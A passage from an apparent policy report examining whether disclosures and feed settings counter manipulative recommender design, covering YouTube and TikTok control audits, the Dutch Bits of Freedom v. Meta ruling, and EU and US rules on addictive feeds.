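Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect people to discount what they say. They may also feel freer to exaggerate because they think people who have been warned can look after themselves. The second explanation resembles the deception view's claim that a user who has read an honest notice can no longer complain, and it shows how an operator might abuse that claim. A shop that labels a result "Sponsored" may feel entitled to make the result worse. The FTC's allegation that Amazon knowingly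 accepted irrelevant advertisements is a possible example, although nobody has shown that the label was the reason.

The experiment differs greatly from a feed, however. The guessers could not switch advisers and had little chance to learn from experience that the advice was bad, whereas a hotel site that exaggerated would at least risk losing customers to a rival. If disclosure makes people feel freer to give biased advice, that effect would have to act on the employees who choose the recommender's weights.

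In later experiments by Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, people sometimes felt more pressure to follow advice after the adviser had disclosed a conflict of interest, because refusing would have looked like an accusation of dishonesty. The pressure eased when someone else disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. Someone scrolling through search results alone has no adviser to offend, so this effect probably matters much less for rankings than for advice from a doctor.

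More generally, knowing about an influence does not always help people resist it. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *From Awareness to Action*, cite earlier research that found this with dark patterns. They therefore built a browser extension that explained the dark patterns on a page and also let people alter them. Fifteen people tried it for two weeks and learned things about dark patterns that they could apply elsewhere. Because the extension combined explanations with controls, the trial can't show how much the explanations would have achieved alone.

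The temptation model illustrates the same point with numbers. In the invented example of an evening's viewing, the viewer gives enrichment a weight of 0.25 when choosing and picks the clip of a celebrity quarrel over the popular science show. A notice above the player would change this choice only if it raised that weight above about 0.44, where the show's score (4 + 3λ) overtakes the clip's (8 − 6λ). A blunt enough notice might do that on the first evening, but it is hard to believe that it would still do so on the hundredth.

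### Which disclosures help

Disclosures have worked best when they were brief, appeared where people were choosing, and stated the fact that would change their minds, usually that someone had paid. Trivago's last disclosure was in the right place, beside the "View Deal" button, but it read "How payments to us affect ranking", so visitors had to look further to learn the effect. "This site pays us more than the cheaper one" would have informed them on the spot. Similarly, Spotify could replace its general website notice with a few words about the commission, shown while a Discovery Mode song plays.

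An engagement objective is harder to label because it applies to every item in the feed, and people would soon stop noticing a warning that appeared on all of them. A single sentence at the top of the feed, such as "We choose these videos to keep you watching," seems more promising. It could appear when someone first opens the feed and again when the objective changes. This suggestion extrapolates from research on paid results, but a platform could easily test it by showing the sentence to some users and asking them a week later what the feed is designed to do. A regulator could ask for the results, which would be better evidence than an auditor's opinion that the language is plain and intelligible.

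Long explanations are still useful to journalists, regulators and researchers, who can compare a system card with internal documents. Written commitments also make it easier to show that an operator has lied. Detail is worth publishing for this purpose, including ranking weights where publishing them would not help spammers. However, a document that helps a few hundred specialists should not be counted as informing millions of users.

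## Do feed settings give users real control?

Someone who reads "We choose these videos to keep you watching" can do little about it unless the app also lets them change what it chooses. Most large platforms have settings for this, including buttons for rejecting a recommendation and feeds that show posts from followed accounts in chronological order. If people can find these settings and they work, they might answer the charge of manipulation better than disclosure can, because it is hard to say that a ranking manipulated someone who could easily have turned it off. Tests and a Dutch court case have shown that the settings are often hard to find or don't work.

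### How a setting can mislead

Suppose the invented video app adds a switch labelled "Show me less of this". The switch might barely affect the ranking, turn off whenever the viewer closes the app, or control the home screen but not the autoplay queue. In each case the viewer is wrong about what the switch does and the operator knows it, so the deception view applies.

The operator could also hide the switch four menus deep, or offer a calmer feed that lacks search and messages. A viewer might understand either arrangement and still give up on switching. That is closer to manipulation, because the operator gets its way by wearing people down.

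A bad setting also gives the operator an excuse. If few people use it, the operator can say that users have chosen the feed they get, which is the revealed preference argument again.

### YouTube's feedback buttons

In 2022, the Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for an open internet, published *Does This Button Work?*, a test of YouTube's controls. It used data from 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension that put a "Stop Recommending" button on every suggested video. Clicking the button pressed one of YouTube's own buttons in the background. The researchers randomly assigned one of these to each volunteer and looked at how many similar videos YouTube then recommended.

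Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, used automated accounts instead. In August 2022, each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as the political left or the alt-right, and then used a single control 40 times to try to get rid of that topic. They also surveyed American adults about whether they knew the controls existed. The table compares their results with Mozilla's figures, as reported in Deccan Herald's *YouTube's dislike button rarely shifts recommendations, researchers say*.

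| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) | Users who knew of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% | 35% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% | 51% |
| Dislike | 12% | 30% or 45%, depending on which videos the account disliked | 94% |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% | 56% |

The two studies' results differ most on "Not interested", which was the weakest control in Mozilla's study and the strongest in Liu and colleagues'. Liu and colleagues point out that Mozilla's volunteers could keep watching videos like the ones they had rejected, which would have signaled interest to YouTube. Their own automated accounts never did this. Both results could be right, since the button may work for an automated account that clicks it 40 times and watches nothing, but not for a person who clicks it twice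 and keeps watching as usual. Mozilla's figure is probably the better guide to what people experienced, though both figures are now four years old.

None of the controls significantly affected the recommendations YouTube shows beside a playing video. A user who had cleared a topic from the homepage could still see it beside videos, and could not have known this from the button.

Another problem is that the control nearly everyone in the survey knew, the dislike button, was one of the least effective in both studies. "Don't recommend channel" made the rejected channels almost disappear, but YouTube filled much of the gap with other channels on the same topic.

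### "Not interested" on TikTok

In a newer audit, *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when someone stops pressing the button. They ran automated accounts on TikTok's mobile app and found a way to copy an account's viewing history onto new accounts. This let them treat accounts with the same history differently and compare the results.

Each account first watched every video on one topic (cooking, fitness or sports betting) and skipped the rest. TikTok quickly adjusted their feeds. Over the next 200 videos, 44.5% of the betting account's feed was about betting, compared with 1.5% for an account that had shown no interest in any topic.

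In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not interested", which is about the share a stranger would see. So the "Not interested" button works, at least for a determined user. But people have to open the share menu or press and hold the video to find it, and Kaplan and colleagues suspect that many users don't know it is there.

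The researchers then had some of the accounts start watching the topic again. They counted a relapse if one of these accounts received significantly more of the topic than its twin, which kept rejecting it. Accounts that had only skipped videos relapsed in 11 of 15 runs, and accounts that had used the button relapsed in 5 of 15. Betting came back less often than cooking or fitness.

When a feed brings back videos that a user had rejected, whether this is a fault depends on why the user started watching them again. Someone who has changed their mind about cooking videos would want them back. Someone trying to give up gambling, who watches one betting clip in a weak moment, would want the app to keep hiding them. In Frankfurt's terms, pressing "Not interested" expresses a desire about one's desires, while watching the clip only shows the desire itself. TikTok seems to weigh both together when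 choosing what to recommend, and enough watching can outweigh the request.

These accounts only watched, skipped and rejected, and had no other interests that could have replaced the unwanted topic. Kaplan and colleagues accept that real users who find the button useless may also be right, because a statistically significant reduction can still be smaller than people expect.

### Controls that work as placebos

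Users' own impressions are a poor way to find out whether a setting works. In 2018, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues published an experiment in which people used controls for a social media feed, some of which worked and some of which had random effects. People were more satisfied with their feeds when they had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When a feed didn't match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves.

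Placebo controls are tempting to the companies that install them because, like dummy thermostats, they can satisfy users without doing anything. A company that judged its settings by user satisfaction would have no reason to make them work. It could even end up with a placebo control in good faith, if an engineer changed the ranking system, the switch stopped having any effect, and nobody complained.

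Users can also underestimate what a setting does. Many of the 2,757 people Mozilla surveyed felt that YouTube's controls changed nothing, although Mozilla's own test found small effects. Measuring a setting's effect requires comparing accounts that use it with accounts that don't.

### Legal rights to another feed

Article 38 of the DSA applies to very large platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender, they must offer at least one option that doesn't use profiling, the automated use of personal data to infer someone's traits or interests. Article 27(3) covers online platforms more generally. If a platform offers several ways of ordering a feed, it must let users select and change their preferred one at any time, and the control must be "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the interface where the ranking happens.

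China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies to offer either an option that doesn't target personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch algorithmic recommendations off. When a user switches them off, the company must stop them immediately. Users must also be able to select or delete the tags that describe their interests.

The United States has no federal equivalent. The Filter Bubble Transparency Act, first introduced in the Senate in 2019, would make large platforms tell users when a ranking relies on data they have not expressly provided for that purpose, and let them switch to a version that doesn't, though that version could still use the accounts they follow. The Senate passed the act in 2024 as part of a children's safety bill, but the House did not vote on it.

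All three measures are mainly about the data that goes into a ranking, and none of them gives users a switch for its purpose. The general scoring formula makes the difference plain. Without profiling, an operator can replace each prediction for user u with an average over all users:

score(i) = w₁·p₁(i) + w₂·p₂(i) + … + wₙ·pₙ(i) + b(i)

Turning off profiling leaves the weights and the business term b in place. In the invented social network, an advertiser's post that scores 0.15 for predicted likes and comments and gets a bonus of 0.20 would total 0.35, still beating an unpaid post that scores 0.30. The user would see a less personal feed that serves the same hidden purpose. Sorting by time removes the engagement weights, but the DSA doesn't require platforms to offer it.

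### Bits of Freedom v. Meta

The leading case on these rules came from the Netherlands. In September 2025, with a parliamentary election due on 29 October, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in summary proceedings, a fast procedure for urgent matters. The group argued that Facebook and Instagram made it hard to find a feed not based on profiling and impossible to keep one.

The Amsterdam District Court assessed Instagram and Facebook screen by screen, according to CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose*. Instagram's home screen passed on iPhones and on the web, where users could switch directly from "For You", but failed on Android, where the option was hidden behind the logo. On Facebook, users had to look for the chronological feed in a menu, away from the posts it would reorder. Facebook's short-video feed, Reels, had no non-profiled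 version. Meta pointed to its search page, but the court did not accept search as a substitute for a recommender.

Even if users found the alternative feed, both apps returned them to the profiled feed when they moved to another section or reopened the app. Bits of Freedom (2025) also complained that users who chose the alternative lost direct access to their messages.

On 2 October, the court ruled that Meta was breaking the law. It reasoned that users choose a non-profiled feed deliberately, and that opening another part of the app cannot plausibly count as a decision to undo that choice. Anyone who wanted to keep the feed would have to choose it again every time they used the app, which the court thought would lead to "choice fatigue" and interfere with their autonomy (quoted in Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*).

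For this reason the court also found a breach of Article 25, which forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to choose freely. The article doesn't mention dark patterns, but DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025) explains that a recital to the law uses the term for practices that impair choice "either on purpose or in effect". Bits of Freedom therefore didn't have to prove that anyone at Meta had meant to exhaust people. It also didn't matter whether users believed anything false. Someone could know exactly how the reset worked and still be worn down by it, so the ruling fits the manipulation view better than the deception view.

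Resets also seem objectionable under the temptation model. In the invented example of an evening's viewing, the viewer thinks the documentary is better but chooses the celebrity clip. If the setting lasted, the viewer could decide once, for example at breakfast, instead of having to decide again each night, when the clip is most appealing.

The court ordered Meta to keep Dutch users' choices in place across sections and sessions, and to make the non-profiled option directly accessible on the screens where it had not been. If Meta did not comply within two weeks, it would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. The court refused some requests, including one to label feeds "Profiled". It didn't decide whether the missing messages were a dark pattern, because Bits of Freedom had not asked for an order about them.

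Meta had argued that the changes would take at least six to twelve months and that any order should lapse after the election, then less than two months away. Fabbri observes that the two arguments together amounted to never making the changes. By late October, Meta was telling the appeal court that it could finish by 31 January. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) accepted that a rushed temporary fix would carry more risk and save little time, and suspended the orders until 31 December. Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, after about three months of work, roughly half its minimum estimate.

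On appeal, Meta dropped its challenge to the finding that it had broken the DSA, although it still disagreed and said it would contest the point in full proceedings. The 10 March judgment of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) was mostly about urgency and money. The court upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which is less than Meta's hourly revenue. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. The court also rejected a complaint that the small "v" beside "For You" was too obscure, because people commonly recognise it as a dropdown menu symbol.

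About 4% of users were not due to get the changes until mid-March, a delay Meta attributed to bugs and other technical problems. If that counts as a breach for every day from 1 January to 15 March, the penalty would be €7.4 million. In August, Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) reported that Meta now appeared to be complying with all the orders, but that the two sides were still discussing whether it had done so in time.

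Checking the changes was difficult because Meta released them in phases and often shows different versions of a screen to different groups of users. When testers saw the wrong version, they couldn't tell whether they had found an experiment, a bug or a refusal to comply.

Meta has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will examine only whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. If Meta wins, Fabbri writes, it may restore the version of the feed that people see in the rest of the EU. Meta says the issue belongs with the European Commission and other European regulators. By the end of July 2026, the Commission had not published an official interpretation of Article 27(3), so a preliminary ruling that protects only Dutch users was still the most detailed account of what the article requires.

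### How many people switch

Good public data on the use of non-profiled feeds is scarce. In August 2025, the Commission's enforcement team invited bids for research that would show, among other things, how often people switch to one. About a quarter of participants in the 2023 X experiment were already using a chronological feed when it began, which gives a rough idea of use. But that share may not hold for other users or platforms, because the participants were volunteers and X puts the two feeds side by side at the top of the screen.

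Most evidence about how people respond to a chronological feed comes from people who didn't choose one. In the 2020 election experiment, chronological feeds reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram. But in a 2018 internal test, which the journalist Alex Kantrowitz described in 2021, Facebook turned off most of the News Feed's ranking for a tiny share of users. They scrolled for longer, apparently looking for something interesting, and hid 50% more posts. People who want a chronological feed may well react differently from the people in these studies.

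Low uptake of a non-profiled feed would be hard to interpret. It could mean that people like the profiled feed, or that they don't know about the other one, just as 44% of Americans in the YouTube survey didn't know about "Not interested". Meta has data that could help separate these explanations, and a regulator could ask for it. Meta knows how many Dutch users chose a non-profiled feed before and after January 2026, when the option became easy to find and keep, and could compare them with users in Belgium, where the order doesn't apply. The 4% who got the changes late would be an even better comparison if they were a random group.

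### Four standards for a setting

The tests and the Dutch rulings suggest four standards, which someone outside the company could check without seeing any code:

| Standard | What the app should do | How to check it | Position in the Dutch case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access | Put the switch on the screen that shows the feed, with a plain label | Count the taps from the feed to the switch | Required. A menu elsewhere is not enough, but a dropdown arrow is |
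| Equal prominence | Present both feeds alike and give them the same functions | Time new users as they look for each feed, and list what each one lacks | Not required. The court refused the labels and didn't rule on missing functions |
| Persistence | Keep the choice until the user changes it | Change section, then close and reopen the app | Required |
| Honest effect | Do what the label says, everywhere the user would expect | Run matched accounts with the setting on and off | Not at issue |

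DLA Piper advises all online platforms to assume by default that users expect their choice of feed to persist. This is prudent, though a preliminary ruling in one country doesn't bind courts in others. Also, someone who opens the chronological feed to catch up with one friend may not want it to stay on. An app could ask the first time whether to use the feed just this once or always, and remember the answer.

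Companies have most reason to resist the standard of equal prominence, since it takes away the advantage of the default. The Dutch orders also leave their largest gap on this standard, because Meta could satisfy them with a feed that is easy to reach and stays selected but lacks useful functions.

Testing whether a "Not interested" button works as labeled requires a standard, because the label doesn't specify how much less of a topic the user will see. A reasonable minimum would be that a rejected topic appears no more often than it would for a user with no history on the app, both on the homepage and beside a playing video. TikTok's button came close to this in the cooking test. For topics such as gambling, the app could also ask before showing them again, so that one lapse wouldn't cancel the user's request.

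These standards make it easier both to leave a profiled feed and to return to it. A viewer who chooses the calmer feed in the morning can undo that choice with one tap at night. Some people might prefer a setting with a delay. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would address the same problem with an off switch for addictive features.

### The "Better Feeds" proposals

A better switch is of limited use if the only alternative is a feed that shows the newest posts first, which rewards whoever posts most often. In *Better Feeds*, published in March 2025, the Knight-Georgetown Institute proposed that the choice should include something better. Its central idea is long-term user value, meaning results that match what people want for themselves when they think ahead. The main proposals are:

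- Platforms should offer an easily accessible choice of recommenders, at least one of them designed for long-term user value, and should respect what users say they want to see or block.
- Minors should get a recommender of that kind by default.
- Platforms should disclose the data and weights behind their rankings, and the measures they use to judge long-term value and their own product teams.
- They should keep some users out of design changes for a year or more, compare them with everyone else, and publish the results.

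Unlike Article 38 of the DSA, the first proposal addresses the purpose of a ranking. It also has philosophical support from *Recommended Selves*, which argues that recommenders would best help people live by the desires they endorse if users could control these systems and understand the reasons for their recommendations.

One objection is that there is no agreed measure of long-term value. An operator could claim that anyone still using the app after a year must value it, and then build its "long-term" feed for retention. The institute's answer is that companies should disclose which measure they use. Disclosure would let outsiders see when a company had simply substituted retention for value, but it wouldn't settle whether survey answers, good sleep or renewed subscriptions are the right measure.

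The disclosures would also face the familiar objections about spam and compelled speech. A company that ran the year-long comparisons well might produce evidence for the next lawsuit against it, so it would have a motive to choose to measure outcomes that rarely show harm. Someone outside the company would have to approve the outcomes before the experiment began.

The default for minors may matter more than the choice for adults, because a default reaches people who never open a settings menu. Evidence from YouTube suggests that this is a large group. But with a default, the operator or a legislator decides what is good for them, and a teenager who likes the ordinary feed could reasonably ask why someone else's idea of long-term value should come first.

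## Should the law restrict the design itself?

A feed setting helps only the people who find and use it. Lawmakers can instead restrict the design for everyone, either by banning particular practices or by holding companies responsible for the harm a design causes. The EU already does some of both, and in November 2026 the European Commission proposed a consumer law that would go further. New York and California have laws against personalised feeds for minors, and American juries have begun to award damages. Most of these rules deal with visible features or provable harms, so they often don't cover a hidden ranking purpose.

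### The EU's ban on deceptive interfaces

Article 25 of the DSA, which the Dutch court applied to Meta, forbids online platforms from using their interfaces to deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their choices. The wording fits both the deception view and the manipulation view. It may even cover a ranking, because the act defines an online interface as "any software", including websites and apps.

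The article's next paragraph narrows the ban considerably by excluding practices already covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The directive covers nearly everything a business does to promote or sell a product to consumers. Consumer law therefore governs a fake countdown that hurries people into buying, and data protection law governs a misleading consent box. That leaves Article 25 to cover mainly designs that impair choices without selling anything or asking for data, such as the resets to the profiled feed that the Dutch court found unlawful.

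In December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X for three breaches. One breach, under Article 25, concerned the blue checkmark. X sold the mark without meaningfully checking who the buyers were, and the Commission found that this misled users about which accounts were genuine. The DSA doesn't require platforms to verify users, but it prohibits them from falsely claiming to have done so.

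This was about as simple as a deception case gets, yet the regulator took nearly two years from opening proceedings to reach a decision. The decision did not address the hidden ranking boost that came with the same subscription.

### Treating a feed as a risk

Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require very large platforms to assess, at least once a year, the serious risks that their services create, including risks to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being. Platforms must consider how the design of their recommenders contributes to these risks. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them, which may include changing the recommender.

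Neither article mentions addictive design, but DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* argues that they cover it anyway, because a recital to the act refers to interface design that "may stimulate behavioural addictions". If the invented video app had enough users, it would have the same duties whether or not it told them that it chose clips to keep them watching.

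The Commission's case against TikTok is the main test of these articles. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to assess and mitigate the risks of infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its personalised recommender (Verfassungsblog, 2026). TikTok called this description of its platform "categorically false".

The European Commission issued further preliminary findings on 6 November, about "rabbit holes". According to its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission's complaint that the system "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest". This directly challenges the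 argument from revealed preference, because someone who watches forty videos about weight loss may be ill, and their viewing record would look the same as an enthusiast's.

*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials told journalists they were "addressing a business model" and that no EU regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender before. The legal charge is only that TikTok did not analyse the risk properly or do enough about it, and a company could answer that charge while continuing to rank by engagement.

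*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's risk report for 2025. In the report, TikTok accepts that repeated viewing of what it calls "Concentrated Content" may harm people even when every video follows the rules. But it rates all "Online Engagement Risks" together, as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them, so readers cannot tell how it rated the recommender's contribution to those risks.

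TikTok's main safeguard is its "dispersion" models, meant to avoid showing a run of similar videos. The report does not specify how much repetition they allow. As evidence that the risk has fallen to medium, TikTok cites the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that break no rules, so, as Isola points out, the removals don't show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme. TikTok could have measured that directly by running matched accounts with and without dispersion and counting the repeats.

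TikTok disputes the November findings too, and it can still examine the evidence and reply. If the Commission confirms the findings, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) counts five sets of preliminary findings against TikTok so far, without far-reaching consequences for the company. Nine months after the February findings, the Commission had not made a final decision on them. It has set out a detailed complaint about engagement ranking under Articles 34 and 35, but there is no ruling yet that such ranking is unlawful.

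### What the Digital Fairness Act would ban

The Commission's proposal for a Digital Fairness Act (2026), or DFA, would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and replace its 27 national versions with one directly applicable regulation. The proposal would keep the directive's rules on misleading and aggressive selling and add a chapter on digital practices. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have not yet taken positions. If they adopt the proposal unchanged, it will apply 12 months after it enters into force.

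Article 10 would forbid traders to run online interfaces in ways "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. *What the Commission's Proposal Would Change* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) notes that this closely follows Article 25 of the DSA. Unlike Article 25, it would apply to every trader with an online interface, and it would close the gap left by the DSA's exception for consumer law.

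An annex lists ten practices that would be unfair in all circumstances. They include fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways of refusing, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). *EU moves to outlaw dark patterns and subscription traps* (The Next Web, 2026) adds false claims of low stock and pre-ticked extras. A regulator who found one of these practices would not have to show that it had changed anybody's behaviour, which is the slow part of most cases. Existing law often prohibits these practices already, as Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at European Digital Rights, accepts, but they have spread anyway.

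The Commission could add to the ten without new legislation. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, but want the power to cover the whole blacklist, not only its digital section. This matters for rankings because the ban on hidden paid positions in search results is in the older part of the list. With the wider power, the Commission could extend that ban to social feeds, whereas under the proposal it would have to find a way to list the practice anew as a deceptive design.

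The Commission could itself investigate infringements that are widespread across the EU and fine companies up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or €600 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices* (Benton, 2026) reports that this power depends on a separate reform of consumer law enforcement. The DFA could therefore pass before the Commission has the power.

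The DFA would also change what the DSA covers. References in EU law to the old directive would become references to the DFA, including the one in Article 25's exception. The DFA also treats continuing to use a service, not just buying something, as a "transactional decision". Much of what a feed does to keep people scrolling could then fall under consumer law instead of Article 25. Users would not necessarily be worse off, since Article 10 is nearly the same, but a group such as Bits of Freedom might have to argue its next case under a different law and before a different authority.

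### An off switch for autoplay and endless scrolling

Article 17 of the DFA covers addictive design, naming autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and engagement streaks, which reward people for returning to an app day after day. Services would have to let users turn off features that the service designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably have foreseen would encourage it. Because foreseeability is enough, regulators would not have to prove what anyone at the company intended. This test also fits Klenk's account of manipulation, in which a feature's function matters more than the designer's state of mind.

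The Commission considered stronger restrictions on attention-maximising features. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a senior official called turning them off "a real possibility" in early 2025. The options then included disabling them by default, letting users opt out of algorithmic recommendations, and banning particularly harmful features aimed at children. In its impact assessment, the Commission rejected switching attention-maximising features off by default for everyone, partly because this might disrupt business models and consumers' experience.

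Protecting consumers' experience is a weak reason on its own to keep autoplay on by default, because people who like it could turn it on once and leave it on. Turning it off by default would also do little harm to companies' business models if most viewers want autoplay, since they would switch it back on. Companies would lose a lot only if many viewers didn't want the feature enough to press a button for it.

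That doesn't quite settle the matter in favour of turning autoplay off by default, because some people who would enjoy it would never discover it, just as many YouTube users have never heard of "Not interested". A large group of people never change any setting, so lawmakers have to decide which unwanted default is worse for them. Autoplay that keeps someone up until two in the morning seems worse than having to reach for the remote to play the next video.

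Domínguez de Olazábal cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be off unless users opt in. This is weak evidence of what the public wants, because the figure leaves out everyone who opposed action, and people who answer EU consultations aren't typical citizens.

Her stronger argument is a comparison between off switches and cookie banners. EU law gave people a right to refuse tracking, and companies made refusing difficult. People grew tired of the banners, and their irritation became an argument for weakening privacy law. She expects companies to make off switches confusing too, which would lead to complaints that the EU has ruined the internet.

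The comparison with cookie banners holds in one important respect, because the companies designing the off switch would gain if people failed to use it. But a cookie banner fails by getting in everyone's way, whereas an off switch is more likely to fail by sitting in a menu where nobody sees it. Article 29 of the DFA would offer some protection by forbidding any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new chapter. The Dutch ruling against Meta also shows that a court can deal with a switch that keeps resetting itself.

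She also asks whether a company could defend a feature by arguing that it cannot be manipulative if users were free to turn it off. The proposal is unclear about this, which could be fixed by adding a sentence stating that an off switch does not excuse an otherwise unfair design.

In an experiment with 76 Netflix users in the United States, Brennan Schaffner and colleagues found that turning autoplay off significantly reduced both the length of viewing sessions and average daily viewing time. The study was small, and watching less is not necessarily better, but the result suggests that autoplay leads people to watch more as well as saving them the trouble of pressing a button.

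### Would a hidden ranking purpose be covered?

Even if the video app fully obeys Article 17 and a viewer switches off autoplay and endless scrolling, the recommender still picks every clip for the viewing time it will produce.

The temptation model shows why this matters. In the invented example of an evening's viewing, the celebrity clip has a choice score of 6.5, the popular science show 4.75, and the novel on the bedside table 3.75. If having to press a button takes one point off everything in the app, the clip falls to 5.5 and the viewer still watches it. The science show falls to 3.75 and ties with the novel, although it would have done the viewer more good than the novel. Removing a feature makes the whole app a little less tempting, including the good parts, while changing the ranking could put the science show on the screen in place of the clip.

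Users can see all the banned patterns that Domínguez de Olazábal and The Next Web describe. Article 10's general ban is wider, but it would cover a scoring formula only if a court accepted that the formula is part of an "interface". *Dark Patterns and Addictive Designs* recommends that EU law settle the question by defining dark patterns to include algorithmic systems. A policy brief from the DSA Observatory (2026) proposes avoiding the question by extending consumer law to every influence that people meet online and treating the exploitation of digital vulnerability as a breach of the care a business owes its customers. The Commission's text recognises that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable, but only if they are grave enough to impair the person's judgment.

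The old rule on misleading omissions looks more promising. A business breaks it by leaving out information the average consumer needs, if the omission is likely to lead that consumer to make a transactional decision they would not otherwise have made. Once "transactional decision" includes staying in the app, a regulator could argue that the invented social network's secret bonus for advertisers is unlawful because people who knew of it would leave, or at least scroll past the top posts. This is close to the fourth condition for an undisclosed intended function, that knowing about the function would matter.

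However, disclosure may not change the average consumer's decision. In the Consumers Union survey, it would have deterred only 30% of people from using a search engine. A court could conclude from such a figure that the average user would have kept using the service. The regulator would do better to argue about smaller decisions, such as whether to click on the boosted post.

Data protection law might also restrict these designs. *Addictive Design and Digital Platforms*, by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), suggests that addictive design may breach several principles of the GDPR, including fairness, transparency and purpose limitation. Purpose limitation means a company may collect personal data only for purposes it has specified. An operator might say it records viewing "to show you what you like", but also use the records to learn what keeps people watching late at night. That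 second use may be for a purpose it never specified, though the operator would reply that the two purposes are the same.

The table applies the main rules to the report's two invented companies. Several entries are predictions about questions no court has decided.

| Rule | Video app that openly ranks by viewing time | Social network with a secret bonus for advertisers |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 25 | Covered only if the design impairs free choice | Probably left to consumer law |
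| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Covered if the app is very large and the risk to well-being is serious | Not covered unless the bonus also creates a listed risk |
| DFA, Article 10 and the rules on omissions | Hard to reach, because users know the purpose | Probably covered, if knowing would change what users do |
| DFA, Article 17 | Must offer an off switch for autoplay and scrolling. The ranking may escape | Bonus not covered |
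| California and New York feed laws | Covered for minors if the feed is personalised | The bonus could stay in a feed that isn't personalised |
| American negligence suits | Covered if a user proves serious harm | Unlikely to be covered |

### Restrictions for minors

Lawmakers have been more willing to intervene in feeds when the users are children. The Commission's guidelines on protecting minors, published in July 2025 under another article of the DSA, recommend switching off autoplay and streaks by default. They also advise platforms to give more weight in recommendations to what minors say they want than to what they watch. This second measure comes closer than Article 17 to regulating a ranking objective, though the guidelines are not binding.

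The DFA leaves age checks to the EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the two are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. If both pass, courts will have to decide what the term means, and a broad reading for children could influence how they read it for adults.

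New York and California each passed a law in 2024 against giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. New York's attorney general published draft rules in September 2025, and the state's law takes effect 180 days after the attorney general finalises them. California's law applies at first where a platform actually knows that a user is a minor, but from 1 January 2027 it is due to require platforms to have a reasonable basis for treating a user as an adult before showing them such a feed. The main dispute in the courts has been about free speech.

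Both states define an "addictive feed" roughly as one that selects or orders posts using information about the user or the user's device, with exceptions for things such as searches and accounts the user has chosen to follow. The name is misleading because the definition doesn't mention engagement or compulsion. The laws would allow a platform to show every teenager the same list of the clips that hold teenagers' attention longest on average, but a feed that used a pupil's age to pick suitable science videos could need a parent's permission.

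A rule based on whether a feed uses personal data is easier to enforce than one based on whether it is addictive, because the use of personal data is a question of fact and experts disagree about which feeds are addictive. But this means the states are regulating the use of personal data when their concern is addictiveness.

### What American juries have decided

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*). The plaintiff was a 20-year-old woman. According to KSL's *Meta asks California judge to throw out landmark social media addiction verdict*, the jury found that the companies had designed their platforms negligently and had failed to warn users of the dangers.

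The jurors awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta and 30% from YouTube, and found that the companies had acted with malice (KFI AM 640, *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether Liability Case*, 2026). Punitive damages brought the total to $6 million. The plaintiffs' lawyers accused the companies of "concealing their addictive and dangerous design features" (quoted in Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). Google replied that YouTube was "a responsibly built streaming platform, not a social media site".

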